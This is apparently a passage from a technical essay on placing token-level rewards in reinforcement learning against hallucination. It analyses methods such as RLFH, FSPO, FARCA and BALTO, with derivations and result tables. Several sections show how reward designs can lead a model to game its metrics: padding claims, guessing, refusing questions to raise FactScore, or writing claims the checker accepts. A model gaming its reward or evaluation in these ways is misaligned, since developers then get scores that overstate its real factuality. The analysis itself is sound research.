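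Dividing each verdict by the length of its claim corrects the total. Each token of a 20-token true claim then gets 0.05, so the claim's rewards sum to 1 again. But suppose a ten-token false claim goes wrong only at its last token, a year. Each token gets −0.1, so the reward-to-go at the year includes only −0.1 from this claim, although writing the wrong year lowered the total reward by much more. The other −0.9 goes to tokens the model had already written.

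Putting the whole −1 on the last token gives every token of the claim, including the year, the full penalty in its reward-to-go. The correct words before the year share the penalty in this response, but they also get the reward whenever the model finishes the sentence with the right year. The last token is therefore the safer place for rewards, as opposed to update weights.

### Shared words and lost claims

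Claims often share words. If the model writes "Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and biology", it makes one true claim and one false one, and both use the words "Curie won Nobel Prizes in". If each word is one token and we ignore "and", the claims share five tokens and each has one of its own. If the reward is the number of true claims minus the number of false ones, the sentence should earn 0. With "chemistry" in place of "biology", both claims would be true and the sentence should earn 2.

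| Rule | Physics and biology | Physics and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of each claim | 0 | 2 |
| Every token, averaging where claims overlap | 0 | 7 |
| Every token, with the false verdict winning where claims overlap | −5 | 7 |
| Every token, with only the wrong word penalised | 5 | 7 |

Xie and colleagues use averaging. Li and colleagues use the false label when labels conflict, but they first narrow each false claim to its wrong words, so the shared words here would keep their positive label, as in the last row. Both teams use their rules to set update weights, where the total has a different role. Using the same rules to set rewards would produce the totals in the table. The three every-token rules would also give a total reward of 12 for the two true claims in separate sentences but only 7 for the combined sentence, which favours repetitive writing. Last-token placement adds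 the rewards of two claims that end on the same word, as in "Pierre and Marie Curie won the prize in 1903".

A checker may quote text loosely, which can make the wrong words hard to find in the response. Li and colleagues search for an exact match first, then ignore differences in formatting marks, then also in spacing, and then also in punctuation. They must then convert character positions into token positions. Re-encoding the finished text can produce different tokens from those the model generated, in which case they decode the original tokens one prefix at a time to find where each one falls. Their checker reports the wrong words in the same call that verifies the claims, which added 0.12 seconds per sample, or about 1% of a training step by their estimate.

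Xie and colleagues check that a claim rewritten to stand alone can still be matched to the original pronoun, and they discard claims they cannot locate. Discarding claims changes the total reward. If the matcher lost one of response B's four false claims, B's total would be 9 instead of 8. If the matcher loses true and false claims equally often, the total shrinks on average but keeps its sign. If it mostly loses claims spread over several phrases, the model could learn to write its doubtful claims that way. Assigning a lost verdict to the last token of its sentence, or of the whole response, keeps the total exact and only makes the reward's placement less precise.

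*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* finds the tokens relevant to each reward by comparing the model's predictions under two contexts, rather than by matching text. The contexts differ only in whether they include the information the verifier uses, such as a reference answer. The method runs the finished response through the model under both contexts, without generating new text, and assigns most of the credit or blame to the tokens whose predictions differ most. In one database query, the model named a table "telefone" when the reference used "phone", and the method placed the penalties mainly on "telefone" and the selected columns. For claim checks, the added information could be the evidence document. The differences measure relevance, so a designer would still have to scale them to make each claim's token rewards add up to its verdict.

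Words outside any claim can get a reward of 0, but they are still trained, because their reward-to-go includes the claims that follow. To leave some tokens out of training entirely, the designer has to set their update weights to 0. Liu and Wang do this for a model that attaches a confidence value to each claim. They apply the factuality signal only to the content of the claims, so that it does not disturb the confidence values, which an earlier training stage had calibrated.

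### When the total is right and the timing is wrong

Suppose the objective is the share of claims that are true. In a response with $N$ claims, an obvious scheme gives a reward of $1/N$ at the end of each true claim and zero for a false one. The rewards sum exactly to the objective, which is 1.0 for A and 0.75 for B.

Suppose the model has written four true claims and can either stop or add a fifth claim that is false. If it stops, each claim earns 0.25 and the total is 1.0. If it continues, each true claim earns 0.2, the false one earns 0, and the total is 0.8. The false claim lowers the total by 0.2, but the whole reduction falls on the first four claims. The rewards after the fourth claim sum to 0 whether the model stops or continues. An algorithm that uses the reward-to-go therefore assigns both choices the same return, so training does not discourage the false claim.

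If the fifth claim is doubtful, with probability $p$ of being true, its expected reward-to-go is $0.2p$, which is more than the 0 for stopping whenever $p>0$. But adding the claim changes the expected share of true claims by $-0.2(1-p)$, which is never positive. At $p=0.5$, the claim lowers the objective by 0.1 in expectation but earns an expected reward of 0.1, so training pushes the model to keep writing.

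The cause lies in the assumption that makes the reward-to-go valid. The exact gradient of the expected return multiplies every token's log-probability gradient by the whole return. Algorithms drop the rewards that came before the token because, on average, they contribute nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}\big(r_s\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\big|\;x,y_{<t}\big)=r_s\sum_{y_t}\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=r_s\,\nabla_\theta 1=0\qquad(s<t)$$

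The first step takes $r_s$ outside the average over possible next tokens. This requires $r_s$ to be the same whichever token comes next, so later tokens must not change earlier rewards. A reward of $1/N$ breaks this rule because $N$ depends on how many claims the model writes later. The dropped terms then no longer average to zero, and they contain exactly the loss that the fifth claim causes.

PPO's value network does not solve the problem, because it learns to predict the same reward-to-go. Plain GRPO avoids it by giving every token a weight based on the whole response's score. Using the full return for every token would avoid it in any scheme, but would bring back the noise that token rewards were supposed to remove.

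### Paying the change in the running share

The problem goes away if each claim earns the change it makes to the share of true claims so far. Let $q_k$ be the share after $k$ claims, with $q_0=0$. The last token of claim $k$ gets

$$q_k-q_{k-1}=\begin{cases}(1-q_{k-1})/k & \text{if claim } k \text{ is true}\\[2pt] -\,q_{k-1}/k & \text{if claim } k \text{ is false}\end{cases}$$

| Claim | Verdict | Reward under the 1/N scheme | Running share | Reward as change in share |
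|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | True | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | True | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | True | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | False | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Total | | 0.8 | | 0.8 |

The rewards in both schemes add up to 0.8, but under the running share the false fifth claim has a reward-to-go of −0.2, compared with 0 for stopping. Each running-share reward depends only on claims the model has already finished, so later claims cannot change it. The penalty for a false claim is smaller after a longer run of true ones, about 0.08 after twelve, because one more claim changes an average over more claims by less. The token rewards reproduce this property of the objective.

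The same method works for any score that a checker can compute on an unfinished response. Chen and colleagues, for example, divide the number of supported claims by one more than the total number of claims. After four supported claims the score is 4/5, and an unsupported fifth claim lowers it to 4/6, so the fifth claim would earn the difference, −0.13. A score that makes sense only for a complete answer, such as a judge's comparison with a reference answer, can be assigned as a reward to the last token.

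*BERT as a Teacher* (2020) criticizes this reward pattern in machine translation. It discusses a method by Bahdanau and colleagues that rewards each word with the change in BLEU, a score for how well the word sequences in a translation match a reference. A perfect translation then earns 1 on its first word and 0 on every later word, although all the words are correct and, the paper argues, deserve a reward. In the table above, true claims after the first also get 0.

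The objection fails because a true claim can have a reward of zero and still get a positive update weight. Suppose the fifth claim is as likely to be true as false. The expected change in the share is −0.1, and once PPO's value network has learned this, a true claim gets a weight of 0 − (−0.1) = +0.1 and a false one gets −0.2 − (−0.1) = −0.1. Without that baseline, the weights would be 0 and −0.2, which give the same update on average but with a different amount of noise. Bahdanau's results also suggest that the zeros did no harm. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (2016), the model scored 23.16 BLEU on validation data with these incremental rewards and 22.61 without them. Removing temporal-difference learning, in which the value network learns partly from its own later predictions, had a much larger effect and lowered the score to 16.36.

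### Cancelling the total when claim checks are only an aid

If the real objective is a correct answer, the running share must not remain in the total. The response with four true claims and a false fifth has collected 0.8 by the end, so its last token gets −0.8. A response that stopped after four true claims has collected 1, so its last token gets −1. The added rewards then sum to 0 for every response, which satisfies the end condition. If the last claim ends on the last token, that token gets both the claim's reward and this correction.

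Some training algorithms are slow to account for a deduction that comes so late. PPO usually computes each token's weight in the update with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which multiplies the direct effect of a reward by a factor $\lambda$ for each token of distance and relies on the value network's predictions for the rest. At $\lambda=0.95$, which Wen and colleagues use, a deduction 100 tokens away has 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its direct effect. Until the value network learns to predict the deduction, a claim early in the response keeps almost its whole bonus, and training can push the policy toward making claims just to collect it. The best policy is still the same, but a short training run might end before the value network has learned to predict the deduction. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes this bias but makes the weights noisier.

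Making token rewards add up to zero can also be a mistake. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, using their balanced update weights as rewards in PPO. Each wrong token would get −1, and the tokens of true claims would split an equal positive total. A response with one wrong token and ten tokens in a true claim would get one reward of −1 and ten of +0.1, which add up to 0. A response with no errors would get 0 on every token, so the two responses would have the same total reward. Only a response with errors and no true claims would score lower.

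PPO might still learn something from these rewards, but only because of their timing. If the wrong token comes last, its reward-to-go is −1, and training discourages it. If it comes first, its reward-to-go is −1 + 10 × 0.1 = 0, the same as in an error-free response, so training with $\lambda=1$ does not discourage it. A smaller $\lambda$ would discourage early errors somewhat, because the positive rewards that follow them would count for less. Li and colleagues warn that PPO's calculations need not keep the weights balanced. The larger problem is that balancing positive and negative values works for weights but removes nearly all the information from a reward.

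### RLFH as a full case

Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), a method by Wen, Lu and colleagues, involves nearly all of these choices. In the first version of their paper, *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), they trained the chat model Vicuna-7B and used a larger model, Mixtral, as the checker. In the 2025 conference version, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B check their own claims against retrieved documents.

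The checker extracts statements one sentence at a time and skips sentences that make no factual statement. An example in its instructions, about a magazine, begins "It was possibly founded in 1923 by Arthur K. Watson" and then describes Watson as a prominent publisher. The checker should list three statements from this example, one each for the date, the founder and his profession.

The checker then compares each statement with the retrieved text and assigns one of five truth labels. It also rates each statement's helpfulness from 1 (useless or irrelevant) to 5 (answers the question). Wen and colleagues convert the truth labels to numbers with a function $f$, set by hand for each model.

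| Model | Correct | Hedged correct | Vague | Hedged wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.35 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −2.2 |

A second function, $g$, converts the helpfulness ratings. For Qwen, ratings from 5 down to 1 become 1.25, 1, 0.75, 0.1 and −0.2. Each statement earns a truthfulness reward of

$$r_{\text{truth}}=\alpha\,f(k_{\text{truth}})\,\big|g(k_{\text{info}})\big|$$

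where $k_{\text{truth}}$ is its truth label, $k_{\text{info}}$ its helpfulness rating and $\alpha$ equals 1. Multiplying by helpfulness makes errors on important points cost more, which Wen and colleagues want because one critical error can lead a model into further errors. The absolute value keeps a useless false statement from earning a positive reward. Each sentence also earns an informativeness reward based on its $N$ statements:

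$$r_{\text{info}}=\beta\,\log\Big(1+\max\big(\epsilon,\;\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(k^i_{\text{info}})\big)\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is 1.2 and is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The floor $\epsilon$ is −0.9, which keeps the logarithm defined. Each additional helpful statement in a sentence adds less reward than the one before, while the penalty for useless statements grows quickly. Wen and colleagues added this reward to keep the model from avoiding errors by refusing most questions or answering very briefly.

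To place the truthfulness reward, the method finds the longest common subsequence of the statement and its sentence, which is the longest series of characters that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The gaps let it match a statement even when the checker has replaced a pronoun with a name. The method then finds the sentence in the response by its longest unbroken match and puts the reward on the token that holds the statement's last character. This matching can miss by a few tokens. In the magazine example, the date statement ends with a full stop, but the sentence has none directly after "1923". Unless the program removes punctuation first, the match can end at the full stop in "Arthur K.", and the words in between share the verdict on the date. The method places the informativeness reward by the same kind of matching, and PPO trains the model on the sum of all the rewards.

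A Qwen sentence might contain one correct statement rated 4 and one wrong statement rated 3. With natural logarithms, the truthfulness rewards are 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 and −1.7 × 0.75 = −1.28, and the informativeness reward is 1.2 × log(1 + 1.75) = 1.21. The total is about 0.39. Without the wrong statement, it would be 0.45 + 0.83 = 1.28, so the error lowers the total by 0.89.

### RLFH and the end condition

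RLFH's total rewards differ between responses to the same prompt, and nothing at the last token cancels them. If these rewards were added to aid another objective, they would fail the end condition and could change the best policy. But their sum is Wen and colleagues' whole objective, so the remaining checks are whether that sum measures what they want and whether each reward is fixed by the time the model has written the token that carries it.

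The summed reward is higher when the same facts are split across more sentences. Two statements rated 4 earn an informativeness reward of 1.2 × log 3 = 1.32 in one sentence and 2 × 1.2 × log 2 = 1.66 in two, a difference of 0.35. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the strength used for Qwen, that difference multiplies the odds of the two-sentence version over the one-sentence version by $e^{35}$ in the optimal policy. A short training run will not get close to that policy, but in a longer run the penalty does little to prevent the shift toward shorter sentences.

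The informativeness reward also makes guessing more attractive, because it does not depend on whether a statement is true. For Qwen, a statement rated 4 in a sentence of its own receives 1.28 if correct and −1.7 + 0.83 = −0.87 if wrong. Adding it increases the expected reward if its chance of being correct exceeds about 40%. With the truthfulness reward alone, the threshold would be about 79%. For Llama, the threshold is 57% with both rewards and 92% with the truthfulness reward alone.

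The timing is mostly sound, since each verdict is applied at the end of its statement. In their formula for the objective, Wen and colleagues write each token's reward as a function of the text up to that token. The helpfulness ratings don't fit this formula because they can also depend on later text. In the first version of the paper, the checker rates the statements together because their importance depends on what else the response contains, and the later rating instructions still show the checker the whole response. A direct answer in the last sentence can therefore lower the rating of a partial answer in the first. This reduces the partial answer's reward after the model has written it, but the rewards for the last sentence's tokens don't include that loss. Using a reward of $1/N$ makes the same mistake, though the helpfulness ratings probably make a milder one, since most ratings will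 change little. Rating each statement given only the text before it would remove the problem.

### Did RLFH's comparison isolate placement?

Wen and colleagues compared models trained with one reward for the whole response, rewards at the end of each sentence, and their usual rewards at the end of each statement. They scored the models with FactScore, roughly the share of an answer's claims that a reference source supports, averaged over the questions a model answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average scores were 0.651 for whole-response rewards, 0.655 for sentence rewards and 0.668 for statement rewards. On requests for biographies, however, the share of prompts answered fell from 0.731 with whole-response rewards to 0.593 with statement rewards.

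The first version of the paper reports a similar pattern for Vicuna-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The claim counts are averages per response.

| Model | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share of questions answered | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.43 | 6.32 | 0.910 | 0.569 |
| Response placement | 7.15 | 5.66 | 0.867 | 0.639 |
| Sentence placement | 11.17 | 6.45 | 0.715 | 0.645 |
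| Statement placement | 13.05 | 8.30 | 0.645 | 0.655 |

Finer reward placement goes with a higher FactScore, more claims per answer and more refusals. FactScore leaves refusals out, so a model can raise its score by refusing questions it would get wrong, and Wen and colleagues found that their model tended to refuse questions it had handled poorly before. If each refusal counts as 0, the score is multiplied by the share of questions answered, which gives 0.55 for response placement, 0.46 for sentence placement and 0.42 for statement placement and reverses the order. This calculation understates the scores of the finer placements, because the FactScore program recognises refusals by typical words and can mistake a hedged answer for one. Even so, the ranking depends on how one values a refusal.

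The differences in FactScore between placements are also small compared with the effects of other factors. In the same Vicuna experiment, the score ranged from 0.638 with GPT-4 as the checker to 0.697 with Vicuna-7B itself, a range more than three times as wide as that between placements. The Vicuna checker's higher score came with only 4.2 correct claims per response. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which did not test RLFH, notes that such metrics credit supported claims even when they are irrelevant to the question. Removing those claims lowered the precision of the methods it tested by 4 to 15 percentage points when they wrote long answers.

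The comparison isolates placement only if the three versions gave each response the same total reward, which Wen and colleagues do not establish. They say only that the response-level reward is feedback "aggregated into a single value" and that the sentence-level reward combines each sentence's feedback into one reward. Either could be a sum, an average or something else. The instructions for their published code, AlignRM's *RLFH*, include a granularity setting and list the values of the truth and helpfulness labels, but do not explain how to combine them.

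The rule matters because the informativeness formula contains a logarithm. Suppose a response has three sentences, each with two statements rated 4. Adding up the sentence rewards gives 3 × 1.2 × log 3 = 3.95, while applying the formula once to all six statements gives 1.2 × log 7 = 2.34. A response-level version that applied the formula once would reward additional claims less, which could explain why that model wrote so few. Averaging would shrink the reward relative to the KL penalty and keep the model closer to its starting point.

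Slow learning could explain the same result even if the reward totals were equal. After training with response placement, Vicuna's claim counts and response rate were still close to those of the untrained model. A single reward at the end reaches early tokens mainly through the value network, and RLFH trains for only one pass over the prompts. In the example script for Qwen, the policy also starts updating before the value network has had any training on its own.

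An experiment could separate these explanations by computing the usual statement and sentence rewards, adding them up, and assigning the sum to the last token, with the same verdicts and KL penalty. Both versions would then have the same best policy, so any remaining difference would come from how reward placement affects learning within the training budget. Wen and colleagues' statement-level version scored higher on the questions it answered, but the higher score can't be attributed to placement alone.

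## Using claim verdicts to reweight the update instead of the reward

RLFH turns each verdict into a reward, and PPO computes the update weights from those rewards. Several newer methods instead change the weights on individual tokens directly, usually starting from the single weight $A$ that GRPO gives a response. The shaping theorem compares sums of rewards, and update weights need not come from such a sum, so the theorem can't establish whether these methods keep the intended objective. Checking that requires working out which tokens each method makes more likely.

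### What a token's weight does

Let $W(s,a)$ be the weight that token $a$ receives when the model writes it after the text $s$, averaged over everything the model might write next. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model has a separate adjustable score for each possible next token after each text. (Real models share parameters between texts.) The average update then changes the score of token $a$ in proportion to

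$$\pi(a\mid s)\Big(W(s,a)-\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,W(s,b)\Big)$$

A token's score rises if its weight is above the average weight of the alternatives at that point. A token with zero weight can still rise in score if the alternatives have negative weights. When the weight is an ordinary return, $W(s,a)$ is the expected outcome of choosing $a$, so the comparison favours tokens that lead to better responses.

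Subtracting a baseline or multiplying the weight by a positive factor keeps the direction of this update at every point in the text, as long as the baseline or factor depends only on the text before the token. A weight based on a verdict doesn't meet this condition because the verdict depends on the token itself, since "1903" may be right where "1905" is wrong. Such a weight can favour a token that the return would discourage.

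### Letting the verdict set the direction

Li and Ng call their method factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO). It scores each of eight responses by adding the answer reward to the average sentence score, and computes $A$ from these scores as GRPO does. It then adjusts the weight for each sentence, using $|A|$ for supported sentences, $-|A|$ for contradicted ones, and $A$ for neutral ones.

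The earlier group of four responses had weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the third reached its wrong answer through one supported, one contradicted and one neutral sentence, GRPO would give −1 to all its tokens. FSPO would give +1 to the tokens in the supported sentence and −1 to the rest. Li and Ng intend this because they want to encourage correct reasoning whether or not the final answer is right.

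Whenever $A$ is not zero, FSPO also reinforces true sentences that have nothing to do with the question. This is derived from the rule and is not an experimental finding. Suppose the question is about a prize, and the model sometimes mentions the scientist's birthplace, which the evidence supports. If the remark appears equally often in good and bad responses, GRPO gives it an average weight of 0. FSPO gives it +1 every time, while neutral sentences still average 0, so the model shifts toward restating the evidence. Even if the remark leads to wrong answers and appears only in the third and fourth responses, FSPO gives it +1, whereas GRPO gives it −1. In Li and Ng's runs, however, FSPO's responses were about as long as GRPO's, so there was no obvious padding.

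They also argue that FSPO can correct a model that is confidently wrong, because any supported or contradicted sentence gets a nonzero weight even when the answer is wrong. That holds only if the scores in the group differ. If the model writes the same wrong response eight times, each one gets $A=0$, so changing the sign of $A$ has no effect.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint, that methods that reward facts can produce chains of correct but irrelevant statements. Its checker checks whether a step uses only the evidence needed for the question, so a true but irrelevant step fails. The method scales each step's weight in the update without changing its sign. When a response has positive $A$, steps that pass keep the full weight and steps that fail get a fraction $\alpha$ of it. When $A$ is negative, steps that fail get the full penalty and steps that pass get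 the fraction $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=0$ worked best.

In an ablation of FaithRL with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three sets of multi-step questions, GRPO gave 82.8% correct answers and 14.4% hallucinated ones. Adding only the reweighting lowered these to 77.8% and 12.0%. Combining the reweighting with a new answer reward, which treats a refusal as better than a wrong answer, gave 82.4% and 7.3%. The method needs training questions with annotated evidence, which many tasks lack. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a different method also named FaithRL, which applies its sentence-level rewards when the final answer is correct.

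### Trusting the verdict only in part

A wrong verdict does a lot of damage when it reverses the direction of an update. FARCA, the method of Xie and colleagues, therefore estimates how far to trust each verdict. After scoring a claim, it removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the checker again. If the score hardly moves, the first verdict may have come from the wording of the claim or from irrelevant text. With $\Delta$ as the change in the claim's score $r$, which runs from −1 to +1, the reliability $w$ and the final weight are

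$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta-0.16)/0.2}},\qquad \bar A=(1-w)\,A+w\,r\,|A|$$

The constant 0.16 is the median change on a sample of the training data. If a response has $A=-1$ and one of its claims scores 0.8, a reliability of 0.9 gives the claim's tokens a weight of $0.1\times(-1)+0.9\times0.8=0.62$, so training reinforces them. A reliability of 0.2 gives them $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times0.8=-0.64$, which is closer to the response's own weight of $-1$. Reliability also scales each claim's contribution to the response reward.

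The published settings don't allow a reliability as low as 0.2. A verdict that doesn't change when the evidence is removed has $\Delta=0$ and $w=0.31$, so it still has almost a third of the influence. With that weight, the claim above would get −0.44.

In a pilot study on 100 questions, Xie and colleagues compared three checkers with human labels. For each checker, verdicts were more accurate the more they depended on the removed sentence. But the test probably works less well for invented claims. If a model makes up a prize that the evidence never mentions, the support score is low both before and after the removal, so the verdict counts as unreliable. In a response with $A=+1$, an invented claim with a score of −0.8 and a reliability of 0.31 gets a weight of $0.69-0.25=0.44$, so training reinforces it. The verdict on a true claim that the evidence states twice also counts as unreliable,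 because removing one sentence leaves the other.

FARCA also reduces the bias toward true but irrelevant sentences without removing it. The table shows the weight on such a sentence when it appears equally often in responses with $A=+1$ and $A=-1$.

| Rule | Weight when A = +1 | Weight when A = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| FSPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FARCA (score 0.8, reliability 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
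| FaithRL of Gui and colleagues (α = 0) | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Xie and colleagues' system matched about 98.3% of extracted claims to their tokens during training. The verdicts reversed the direction of the update on 10.7% of the matched passages. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, FARCA averaged 25.4 on four hallucination benchmarks, compared with 23.2 for GRPO on the same data. Sharing the claim weights across each sentence lowered FARCA's average to 24.4, as did treating every verdict as fully reliable. Rounding claim scores to −1, 0 or +1 lowered it to 24.9.

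These ablation effects are small. The largest drop from sharing weights across a sentence was 1.8 points on HalluQA, or about eight of its 450 questions. The mathematics results are harder to explain. FARCA scored 63.2% on MATH-500 and GRPO scored 53.2%, although both used ordinary GRPO on the mathematics training problems. All three ablated versions scored at least 61%. Training on facts may have helped with mathematics, but some other difference between the runs could also explain part of FARCA's advantage.

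### Weights that cancel within a response

Li and colleagues drop the response's weight. Their method, BALTO, gives each wrong token a weight of −1. If a response has $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ supported ones, each supported token gets $N^-/N^+$, and all other tokens get 0. With 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, the weights are −1 and 0.05. If a response has no errors, all its tokens get 0.

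These numbers would be almost useless as rewards, because they add up to zero for any response with at least one supported token, however many errors it contains. They work as weights because the update compares alternatives at one point in the text and doesn't use the total. For example, when the model chooses between a right year and a wrong one, the wrong year has a weight of −1 and the right one has a weight of zero or more.

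The same comparison shows how confident the model must be before it guesses. Suppose it can write a specific year, which is right with probability $p$, or a vague phrase with a weight of 0. If a right year gets the weight $e$, the year has the higher average weight when

$$p\,e-(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{1+e}$$

At $e=0.05$, the threshold for writing the year is 95%. A fixed positive weight of 1 lowers it to 50%, and removing the positive weight raises it to 100%. Li and colleagues tested such variants with Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, which contains tasks with source documents, and on FinLLM-Eval, which contains financial questions. They measured faithfulness as the percentage of responses without any false claim, and informativeness as the percentage with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response.

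| Weight on supported tokens | Confidence needed to guess | RAGTruth faithfulness | RAGTruth informativeness | FinLLM-Eval faithfulness | FinLLM-Eval informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 86.0 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| Balanced (0.05 in the example) | 95% | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| 0.3 | 77% | 56.0 | 81.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 72.2 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 77.4 |

On both datasets, informativeness rises as the threshold falls, as the derivation predicts. It does not on ConFiQA, a third dataset in which the supplied documents contradict well-known facts. Faithfulness fits the predictions less well. A weight of 0 gave more responses with errors than BALTO did, although it should make the model most cautious, and a weight of 0.3 did worse than a weight of 1. Part of the fall in faithfulness at the higher weights comes from how it is measured, because a response with more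 claims has more chances of containing a false one.

Balancing also limits the gain from padding. Doubling the number of supported tokens halves the weight on each, so their total weight stays the same, whereas with a fixed weight it would double. But balancing also, oddly, makes a true claim's weight depend on how many tokens in the response are wrong. The same claim gets ten times the weight in a response with 30 wrong tokens as in one with 3, and none in a response without errors. If wrong tokens outnumber supported ones, the positive weight exceeds 1.

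The main comparison gives faithfulness first and informativeness second, again for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 / 100 | 40.4 / 100 | 34.6 / 100 |
| GRPO on the share of true claims | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| FSPO, adapted to claims | 94.8 / 97.3 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

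BALTO had the highest faithfulness in all three cases, and again with the smaller Qwen3-4B. Li and colleagues multiply the two scores to get a combined score, and BALTO's was higher than that of every other training method they tried. But training Qwen3-4B with BALTO lowered its combined score from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval, because the trained model made fewer claims.

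The faithfulness scores also come from the model that supplied the verdicts in training, so the gains may partly show that the trained model learned to make claims that this checker accepts. Two separate measures give the gains some support. On ConFiQA, where a program compares answers with references, Qwen3-8B's share of true claims was 80.2% with BALTO and 74.4% with GRPO. On the other two datasets, a different model, DeepSeek-v3.2, rated BALTO's responses higher in most pairwise comparisons.

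Li and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's if four times the average of the squared number of wrong tokens is below the response length. A 100-token response with 3 wrong tokens meets this condition, since 4 × 3² = 36. At the average error rate they measured on FinLLM-Eval, 2.77% of tokens, a response longer than about 326 tokens fails it. On RAGTruth, BALTO's updates were on average about a seventh to a tenth the size of the other methods', but a small update can still move the model in the wrong direction.

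### Wrong labels

BALTO depends on locating the exact words that are wrong. When Li and colleagues extended the penalty to whole claims, faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval fell from 92.5 to 82.4 and informativeness from 57.9 to 46.8.

They also corrupted the labels on purpose. Dropping 20% of the labels on wrong tokens lowered faithfulness to 87.5 and informativeness to 55.7, while marking 20% of the supported tokens as wrong lowered them to 76.5 and 43.4. They conclude that penalising true text does more harm than missing an error.

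Much of this difference may come from the number of labels each change affects. In the response with 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, the first change removes 0.6 labels on average, while the second adds 12 false ones. After the second change, 12 of the 15 tokens with a weight of −1 are true, or 80%. The real checker was much better, since only 19% of the claims it flagged turned out to be true. The corruption was also random, so its effects partly average out over many responses. A checker that always misreads the same kind of table would penalise the same true statements each time.

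Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) got good results from rather noisy labels in *Beyond Math and Code*. Their method, CorVer, picks out the subject and object of each sentence and counts how often they appear close together in Wikipedia, without checking the claim itself. A count of zero adds −0.2 to the sentence's tokens, and a count of 20 or more adds +0.1. In a manual audit of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, as were 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. The method therefore penalises many true sentences and rewards some false ones.

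Even so, the signal helped. On five sets of factual questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 32.6% with answer and format rewards alone and 37.7% with the sentence signal added. Fan and colleagues also tried averaging the signal over the whole response, which gave 35.5%, so about two of the five points came from placing it on individual sentences. Noise may hurt CorVer less because it adds its sentence values to an answer reward. BALTO has no answer reward, so a wrong label alone determines a token's weight. This explanation is a guess, since the two methods also train on different tasks.

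### Dividing by spread and by length

GRPO's division by the spread of a group's scores also changes the weights, even without any verdicts. Li and colleagues work out the result for a reward of 1 or 0 when the model succeeds with probability $p$:

$$A_{\text{success}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At $p=0.9$, a success gets 0.33 and a failure gets −3. Li and colleagues warn that the penalty for a rare failure grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, but in practice the group size limits it. With eight responses, the largest penalty is $-\sqrt7$, or about −2.6, when one response fails and seven succeed.

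They also point out that the average update shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 0. Dividing by the spread reduces this problem because it makes the average update proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.01$, that makes the update about ten times as large. For a single prompt, the division means that training maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. Both rise together, so the best policy for that prompt stays the same. Across prompts, however, the division shifts the balance by giving more influence to those that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

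Dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a trivial difference in claim scores into a large difference in weights. Suppose all four responses in a group give the right answer and their average claim scores are 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.52. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the weights are −1, +1, −1 and +1, the same as if the first and third answers had been wrong. A checker's random variation could easily produce a difference of 0.02. Once a model answers most questions correctly, many of its updates may come from such differences.

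The common form of GRPO also divides each response's update by its length. A 50-token response with $A=-1$ then contributes −0.02 per token, while a 320-token response with the same $A$ contributes −0.003. Continuing a bad response therefore reduces the penalty per token, and ending a good response early increases the positive weight per token. The formula produces both effects even without a reward for length.

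The division also weakens penalties on individual claims. Suppose FSPO gives −1 to each token of a 20-token false sentence. In a 320-token response, the sentence's weights add up to −20/320, or −0.063. In a 640-token response, they add up to −0.031. BALTO divides by the number of wrong and supported tokens, so filler without claims doesn't dilute its penalties, but additional true claims do. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token has the same influence in short and long responses.

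### Redistributing credit without reversing it

The method in that paper, multi-reward-to-token policy optimization (MRTPO), measures how much each token's prediction changes when the model sees what the verifier knows. It then multiplies the response's weight for that reward by

$$w_t=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

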